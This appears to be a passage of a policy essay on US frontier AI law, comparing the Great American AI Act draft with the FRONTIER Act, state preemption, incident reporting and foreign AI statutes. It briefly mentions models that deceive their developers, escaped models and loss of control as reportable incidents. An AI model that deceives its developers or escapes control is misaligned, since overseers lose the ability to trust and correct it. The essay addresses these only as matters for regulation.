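Cybersecurity offers a precedent for both antitrust guidance and a statutory exemption. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. The Cybersecurity Act of 2015 then explicitly exempted such sharing. New guidance could similarly let AI developers exchange test methods and warnings about escaped models, but not prices or release plans. Without it, a company's lawyers may advise against telling a rival about a shared flaw.

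Guidance probably couldn't cover an agreement to pause, because it would directly limit what customers can buy. A safety law would avoid this problem by requiring the same precautions of every developer, so they wouldn't have to agree among themselves.

### The Great American AI Act

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in early June 2026, covered many of these subjects in one bill. On 23 July they introduced the much shorter FRONTIER Act, which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger one. Comparing the draft with the July bill and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) shows what changed.

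| Subject | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks, incident reports and private inspection | Yes, for three years | Yes, with no expiry date |
| Emergency orders to stop a model | No | Yes |
| Permanent federal testing centre | Yes | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Limits on state laws | Yes, for three years | Yes, on fewer subjects |
| Higher penalties for AI fraud and impersonation | Yes | No |
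| AI education, job data and notice of layoffs | Yes | No |
| Cyber defence | Yes | No |
| Research and international standards | Yes | No |

Narrowing the bill let its sponsors improve what was left. They cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, and added the emergency orders and a duty to report a model that deceives its developer. But they dropped the draft's useful requirement to file a report whenever a model's safeguards failed.

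The loss of whistleblower protection is the hardest to justify. The draft's protections borrowed much from Grassley's bill, including double back pay and the ban on waivers. Unlike the draft's safety duties, they would not have expired after three years. Their main definition covered only violations of federal law, although it also referred to an existing statute that protects federal employees who report serious dangers. The July bill would let members of the public report incidents to the Commerce Department in confidence. An engineer could use that channel, but the bill would not protect the engineer's job if the company found out.

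The sponsors don't explain the omission in their summary. One plausible reason is that job protections would involve another committee. Grassley's bill went to the Senate's labour committee, whereas LegiScan shows the FRONTIER Act going first to the House committee on energy and commerce. The draft's sections on criminal fraud and the workforce would have involved still more committees and given more legislators and interest groups a reason to support or oppose the bill. Mollenkamp reported that Trahan had faced significant pushback over the limits on state laws even before the draft appeared.

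Some of the missing parts are in separate bills. In June, the House Science Committee (2026) considered one that would create the testing centre. But splitting the draft separated jobs that belong together. Under the draft, the centre's director would have received incident reports and licensed the private inspectors, with testers working in the same centre. The July bill gives those powers to a new Under Secretary for AI Security, while the committee's text puts the centre under the Under Secretary for Standards and Innovation. If both bills passed unchanged, the Under Secretary for AI Security would have to borrow the other official's testers to check incident reports.

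This one case shows that splitting a bill can speed up drafting, since the sponsors turned one part of the draft into a tougher bill in only seven weeks. It can't show that small acts pass more easily than large ones, because Congress has passed neither version. Splitting also risks leaving out popular, inexpensive protections when nobody takes responsibility for the whole package.

### The international layer

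Belfield's paper describes four institutions that would support one another. Each country would regulate its own developers. An International AI Agency, modelled on the body that inspects nuclear facilities, would check that national rules met a common standard. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that passed this check could import the most advanced chips. The United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models in a joint project with tight security.

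The plan depends on access to chips, which gives governments and companies a reason to accept inspection. Belfield admits that the plan becomes much less attractive if developers find more efficient methods or can spread training across many small sites. The plan also assumes that countries outside the agreement can't make comparable chips. Belfield expects that building the institutions will take years or decades.

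On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web, they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Neither the Paris Call nor Guterres's appeal is binding, so for now a package has to work mainly through national law.

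### What should come first?

Several parts of the package can work alone. Congress could require DNA screening, fund cyber defence or punish AI fraud without deciding who should supervise frontier developers. Regulators could issue antitrust guidance without a new statute. Whistleblower protection can also work alone if it covers serious dangers, as Grassley's bill does. If it covered only violations of federal law, it would do little until Congress had imposed safety duties.

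Other parts of the package work well only alongside another part. Compulsory insurance has little effect unless someone can successfully sue the company. An inspector needs a standard to apply, and a government can't sensibly suspend a model's registration until someone has tested the model. Chip controls are much less effective if foreign spies can copy the weights of models trained on those chips.

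Writers disagree about where to begin because they disagree about what is missing. Hadfield would start with registration, since governments don't yet know enough to write good technical rules. Belfield would first require developers to notify the government and assess risks before each large training run, then tighten security and the monitoring of data centres, and finally require permission to release a model. Weil would put liability at the centre. Narayanan and Kapoor would prioritise resilience, which would favour cyber defence and DNA screening over licences. Obernolte and Trahan kept the duties on frontier developers and left almost everything else for later.

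Legislators could also decide which laws to pass first by asking which delays would be hardest to undo. There is a strong case for passing security rules and whistleblower protection early, because nobody can recall stolen weights, and an engineer who stayed silent about a dangerous test can't go back and stop it. Neither requires Congress to define a safe model or create a new regulator first. By contrast, a register that opens a year late can still record the models that developers trained in the meantime, and a legislature can raise damages after a bad case.

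## When do several laws get in each other's way?

People who complain about a "patchwork" of AI laws usually mean that several legislatures have regulated the same thing. California, New York and Illinois, for example, each require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. One legislature can also pass several laws on different subjects, such as chip exports, DNA orders and whistleblowers. Such laws give a company separate duties, such as guarding its weights and protecting its whistleblowers, whereas overlapping state laws can make it report the same accident to three states.

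Laws on different subjects can clash too. A duty to publish test results, for instance, may conflict with a duty to keep dangerous findings secret. But a legislature that passed both laws can amend either. When two states' laws conflict, neither state can change the other's, so only Congress can impose a common rule, by preempting state law.

### The case for one national rule

Developers sell the same model everywhere. Obernolte and Trahan based their case for preemption on this, arguing in an article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that "Risks created by AI don't stop at state lines". A developer is unlikely to train separate models for California and Texas, so the strictest state can end up setting the rule for people who have no vote there.

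This isn't necessarily unconstitutional. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states. A frontier law that treats local and outside companies alike would probably survive a similar challenge. But the complaint about democracy applies even if the law is valid.

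Conflicting definitions may be a bigger practical problem than duplicated forms. The three state laws define a reportable incident the same way, so a developer can mostly reuse its legal analysis. If ten more states wrote their own definitions, its lawyers would have to check each accident against 11 definitions, and they would need answers from engineers who were still trying to contain it.

The cost of all this is hard to establish. The most prominent figure comes from CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, which have an obvious interest in the result. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the group's chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends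 mainly on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity. It doesn't measure what companies spend on compliance, and it covers state AI laws in general, few of which concern frontier developers.

Privacy law is a closer comparison, though still an uncertain one. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives money from technology companies, estimated that 50 different state privacy laws would cost businesses outside each state about $100 billion a year. That figure is also a projection, and it covers a vast number of ordinary businesses, whereas frontier laws put their heaviest duties on perhaps five to ten companies.

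The number of laws matters more than the cost of any one of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that each separate state law costs a developer $2 million a year. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for the heaviest state duties, three laws would cost 1.2% of revenue and 50 would cost 20%. The three existing laws probably cost less than this because they are so similar. The usual argument that several laws burden start-ups is also weak here, since a start-up below the revenue threshold is exempt from most of the duties. That argument is much stronger for laws on hiring software, which can affect any business that uses the software.

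### The case for letting states act

In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, although Congress had not written any frontier rules of its own. The Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. If it had become law, California, New York and Illinois probably could not have enforced their frontier acts until 2035.

The Stimson Center's *AI Regulation: Bigger Is Not Always Better* (2025) argues that waiting for a comprehensive federal law would leave people unprotected, and that states can test different approaches in the meantime. Its examples include Colorado's tiers of risk, New Hampshire's criminal law on deepfake fraud and Hawaii's funding for AI that forecasts wildfires. Congress could learn which of these work before choosing a national approach.

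Frontier AI laws have tested fewer approaches, because New York and Illinois copied so much from California. The main exception is Illinois's compulsory audits, which begin in 2028. A federal law that overrode them in 2027 would prevent anyone from seeing how they work in practice.

Opponents of preemption also fear that Congress will replace strong state laws with a weak federal one. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the June 2026 draft would replace the floor set by state laws with "a federal ceiling" that states could not exceed.

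But a federal law can set higher penalties than the state laws it replaces. IAPP's *A View from DC* notes that the same draft would have allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, while the state laws cap total penalties at $1 million to $3 million. A developer that violated the federal rule for 30 days could have owed up to $30 million for that one violation.

States may also struggle to run complicated schemes. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) points out that Illinois gave no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for its audits. Without such rules, auditors may compete to be the least demanding. Elon Musk's xAI could comply with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only briefly and in general terms. The Commerce Department, which has decades of experience writing technical rules, could set a minimum quality for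 such documents.

That is a good argument for a federal law, but not for one that bars stricter state rules, because the Commerce Department could write better audit rules while the state acts stayed in force. Bullock supports limited preemption mainly as a fair trade, with Congress removing state laws on transparency, auditing and incident reporting only if it replaces them with strong federal rules on the same subjects.

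### From a moratorium to a floor

After losing in the Senate, the administration tried to restrain the states without Congress. In November 2025 Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", as Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, recounts. The president signed an executive order on 11 December. Its text, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), complains of "50 different regulatory regimes" and orders several steps against them:

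- The Attorney General must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and states on it lose access to some federal broadband money, as far as the law allows.
- Other agencies must consider whether to withhold grants from states with such laws, unless those states agree not to enforce them.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
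- The Federal Trade Commission must explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers.

An executive order can't repeal a state law. The task force has to persuade a judge, and the two commissions can use only the powers that Congress has given them. The threat to withhold money may have influenced some legislators, but New York amended its frontier law in March 2026 and Illinois enacted one in July. Connecticut also passed a broad AI law in spring 2026, although CCIA had asked the governor to veto it.

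The order acknowledged that a lasting solution needed legislation from Congress, and directed officials to draft a law that would leave states free to protect children, decide on data centres and choose what AI their governments buy. The White House published its recommendations on 20 March. Jung thought preemption would still require a bipartisan compromise, even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

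The Great American AI Act, a draft released in June, would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. It defined development as what a developer does before deployment, including training a model, testing it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still have regulated how people use AI and enforced general laws.

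The clause reached beyond frontier safety. According to the sponsors' accompanying document, as reported by Roll Call, it would displace a California law that makes developers summarise their training data, and part of another on watermarks. Bullock found no earlier preemption statute that used the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have had no clear precedent to follow. He thought they would probably read the phrase too broadly for the fair trade he wanted, and he opposed passing the draft as written.

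The July version, the FRONTIER Act, was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives and would limit preemption to three subjects: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in these areas, but would preserve general laws, rules on the use of AI, protections for children and states' control over their own purchases. State attorneys general could also enforce many of the federal duties, though a state's lawsuit would have to pause if the U.S. Attorney General sued over the same violations.

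This was much narrower than the June clause, but it had no expiry date. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive, because they aren't among the three subjects. A state could arguably also pass a much tougher rule than any it has now, such as a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, because a ban isn't a disclosure, audit or reporting requirement. Developers would challenge such a law in court.

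The meaning of "new" is also unclear. A court might read it to mean that duties already in force when Congress acts can continue. But the sponsors' summary, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists the California, New York and Illinois acts as the clause's targets.

If the bill does preempt those acts, there could be a gap before anything replaces them. The preemption clause has no starting date of its own, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law. But the Commerce Department would have 180 days to open its channel for incident reports, and developers a year to publish their federal safety frameworks. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) had warned of the same problem in the June draft. Rep. Lori Trahan's office collected mostly favourable reactions to the July bill in *What They're Saying*, where the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute asks Congress to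 keep the state laws until their federal replacements are ready. Congress could do that by adding one sentence to the bill.

On 19 November Trahan's office published a summary of revisions that would turn the clause into "floor preemption", so that more protective state laws would survive. The sponsors of the SAFE AI outline, released the same day, promised "a floor – not a ceiling", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. Neither proposal has published bill text yet. The wording will matter, because judges may have to decide which of two laws is more protective when one has a shorter deadline and the other covers more kinds of accident.

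The industry has therefore lost ground on preemption since 2025, and it will face a Democratic majority in the House from January. Preemption still has supporters. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework will help consumers and companies only if it is "a unifying, preemptive statute".

### One accident under four federal rules

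Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 a developer discovers an incident that every law involved requires it to report. Nobody is in immediate danger, so the 24-hour emergency deadlines don't apply. California allows 15 days and New York 72 hours. An invented third state allows 48 hours. (Illinois's deadline is the same as New York's.)

| Federal law | Deadlines that matter | First report due |
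|---|---|---|
| **None** | 48 hours, 72 hours and 15 days | Wednesday 3 March |
| **Floor of 72 hours** | 48 hours for the invented state; 72 hours for the federal report | Wednesday 3 March |
| **Ceiling of 72 hours** | 72 hours, for the federal report only | Thursday 4 March |
| **Ceiling of 15 days** | 15 days, for the federal report only | Tuesday 16 March |

Without a federal law, the developer files reports in three states. It makes sense to write one report within 48 hours and adapt it for the other two states, so the different deadlines add little work as long as the contents match.

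A 72-hour floor makes California's slower deadline mostly irrelevant, but the invented state can still demand its report a day earlier. The developer may have more paperwork than before, because it must also report to the Commerce Department. So a floor alone guarantees a minimum of protection but doesn't solve the patchwork problem.

A federal ceiling of 72 hours would replace the state reports with a single federal one. The deadline would be the same as New York's but a day later than the invented state's, which could matter if a model is still attacking that state's hospitals. A 15-day ceiling, the deadline in the June draft, would let the developer report 12 days later than New York now allows.

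The definition of an incident can matter more than the deadline. The July bill's definition includes a loss of control that hurts nobody, so governments would learn of more accidents under a 72-hour ceiling that used it than they do now under the three state laws. Replacing those laws with such a ceiling would therefore improve incident reporting, provided that Congress didn't later weaken the definition.

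### Do broad acts work better abroad?

The European Union has one broad AI Act, and EU countries generally can't add their own requirements on matters it covers, although they may give workers more protection. A frontier developer therefore avoids 27 competing safety laws. But it still has to follow separate EU laws on personal data, cybersecurity, online platforms and product safety, and one accident can fall under several of them.

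In November 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying these laws through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which the European Parliament and national governments took up in 2026. The Commission wanted to delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, and give the AI Office more control over products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It also proposed a single website for reporting incidents under several cybersecurity and data protection laws. The original proposal left out incident reports under the AI Act, so a frontier developer might still have to file those separately.

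South Korea put nearly all its AI rules in one statute, the AI Basic Act, which merged 19 bills and took effect in January 2026. The act combines support for the AI industry with rules on high-impact uses, labels for AI-generated content and safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of computation. One ministry has the lead role. A single act can make a company's duties easier to find, but it doesn't make those duties strong. The maximum fine under South Korea's act is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

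China, by contrast, wrote separate rules for recommendation algorithms in 2022, synthetic images and audio in 2023, generative AI later that year, and labelling AI content in 2025. Gasser's *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field* describes the generative AI measures as putting services offered to the public under government oversight. The Stimson Center reported in 2025 that China was working on a far-reaching AI law, but China's legislature left it out of that year's plan and added a section on AI to the existing Cybersecurity Law instead.

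China's rules fit together fairly well because the same central agency, the Cyberspace Administration, leads on most of them. It created a register of algorithms for the 2022 rules and reused it for later ones. The government also uses this system for censorship, so it is not a model for a democracy. Still, it shows that a country can have many AI laws without a patchwork like America's.

The Stimson Center opposes broad acts because AI isn't one technology. Job losses and new biological weapons differ so much in scale and cause that one policy framework shouldn't cover both, and experts disagree about which dangers deserve attention. A set of narrower laws that legislators regularly update might adapt better. The delays to Europe's act partly support this, since its rules on hiring and other high-risk uses fell behind schedule while its duties for frontier developers took effect in 2025.

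Bullock argues that a broad federal statute can still adapt if it lets an agency revise the details through rule-making. The agency could then update the requirements for audits or safety frameworks without a new vote in Congress, whereas updating dozens of separate laws would require a majority for each one. But Congress would have to say clearly what the agency may change, because courts now read vague grants of power narrowly.

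The Stimson argument is also about how many subjects a law covers, not how many legislatures pass laws. Congress could accept it completely and still preempt the states by passing a narrow act on frontier safety that displaces only state laws on that subject. The July FRONTIER Act came close to doing this.

### Making several laws fit together

Shared definitions are the easiest way to reduce conflict. The three state laws already share theirs, and Gasser describes a joint American and European project to agree on AI terms. But a mistake in a shared definition ends up in every law that uses it. A state could reduce that risk by adding a category, such as stolen weights, to the common definition instead of writing a new one.

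A single reporting portal would let governments keep different laws without making a company write several reports. The July FRONTIER Act would send incident reports to the Commerce Department and let state attorneys general opt in to receive them. Congress could also make the federal form ask for everything that most states need, so that a state with a stricter rule would ask only for the extra information. But a single database of the industry's worst accidents would be very attractive to spies, and every state that opted in would be another place where the reports could leak.

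Under mutual recognition, one government accepts work that a company has already done for another. California's SB 53 allows a version of this. The state's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal reporting rule at least as strict as California's, and a developer that follows the federal rule then satisfies the state one. Drug regulators in the United States and the European Union go further and accept each other's inspections of many drug factories, after each side spent years checking that the other's inspectors were good enough. AI auditors have no comparable record, so governments would first have to agree on what a competent audit is.

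Congress could also limit the number of different rules. The Clean Air Act lets California ask for federal permission to set stricter emission standards for new cars, and other states may copy California's standards but not write their own. Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of standards. A similar arrangement for frontier AI would allow one stricter alternative, though the federal government could later revoke its permission, as Congress and the president did in 2025 with several permissions California had already received.

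Finally, one regulator can take the lead on each company. Under European data protection law, a company deals mainly with the authority in the country where it has its main EU office. For many large American technology companies, that country is Ireland. Other countries' regulators have complained for years that the Irish authority was too slow. They can object to its draft decisions and have sometimes forced it to impose larger fines, but they usually have to wait for it to finish investigating.
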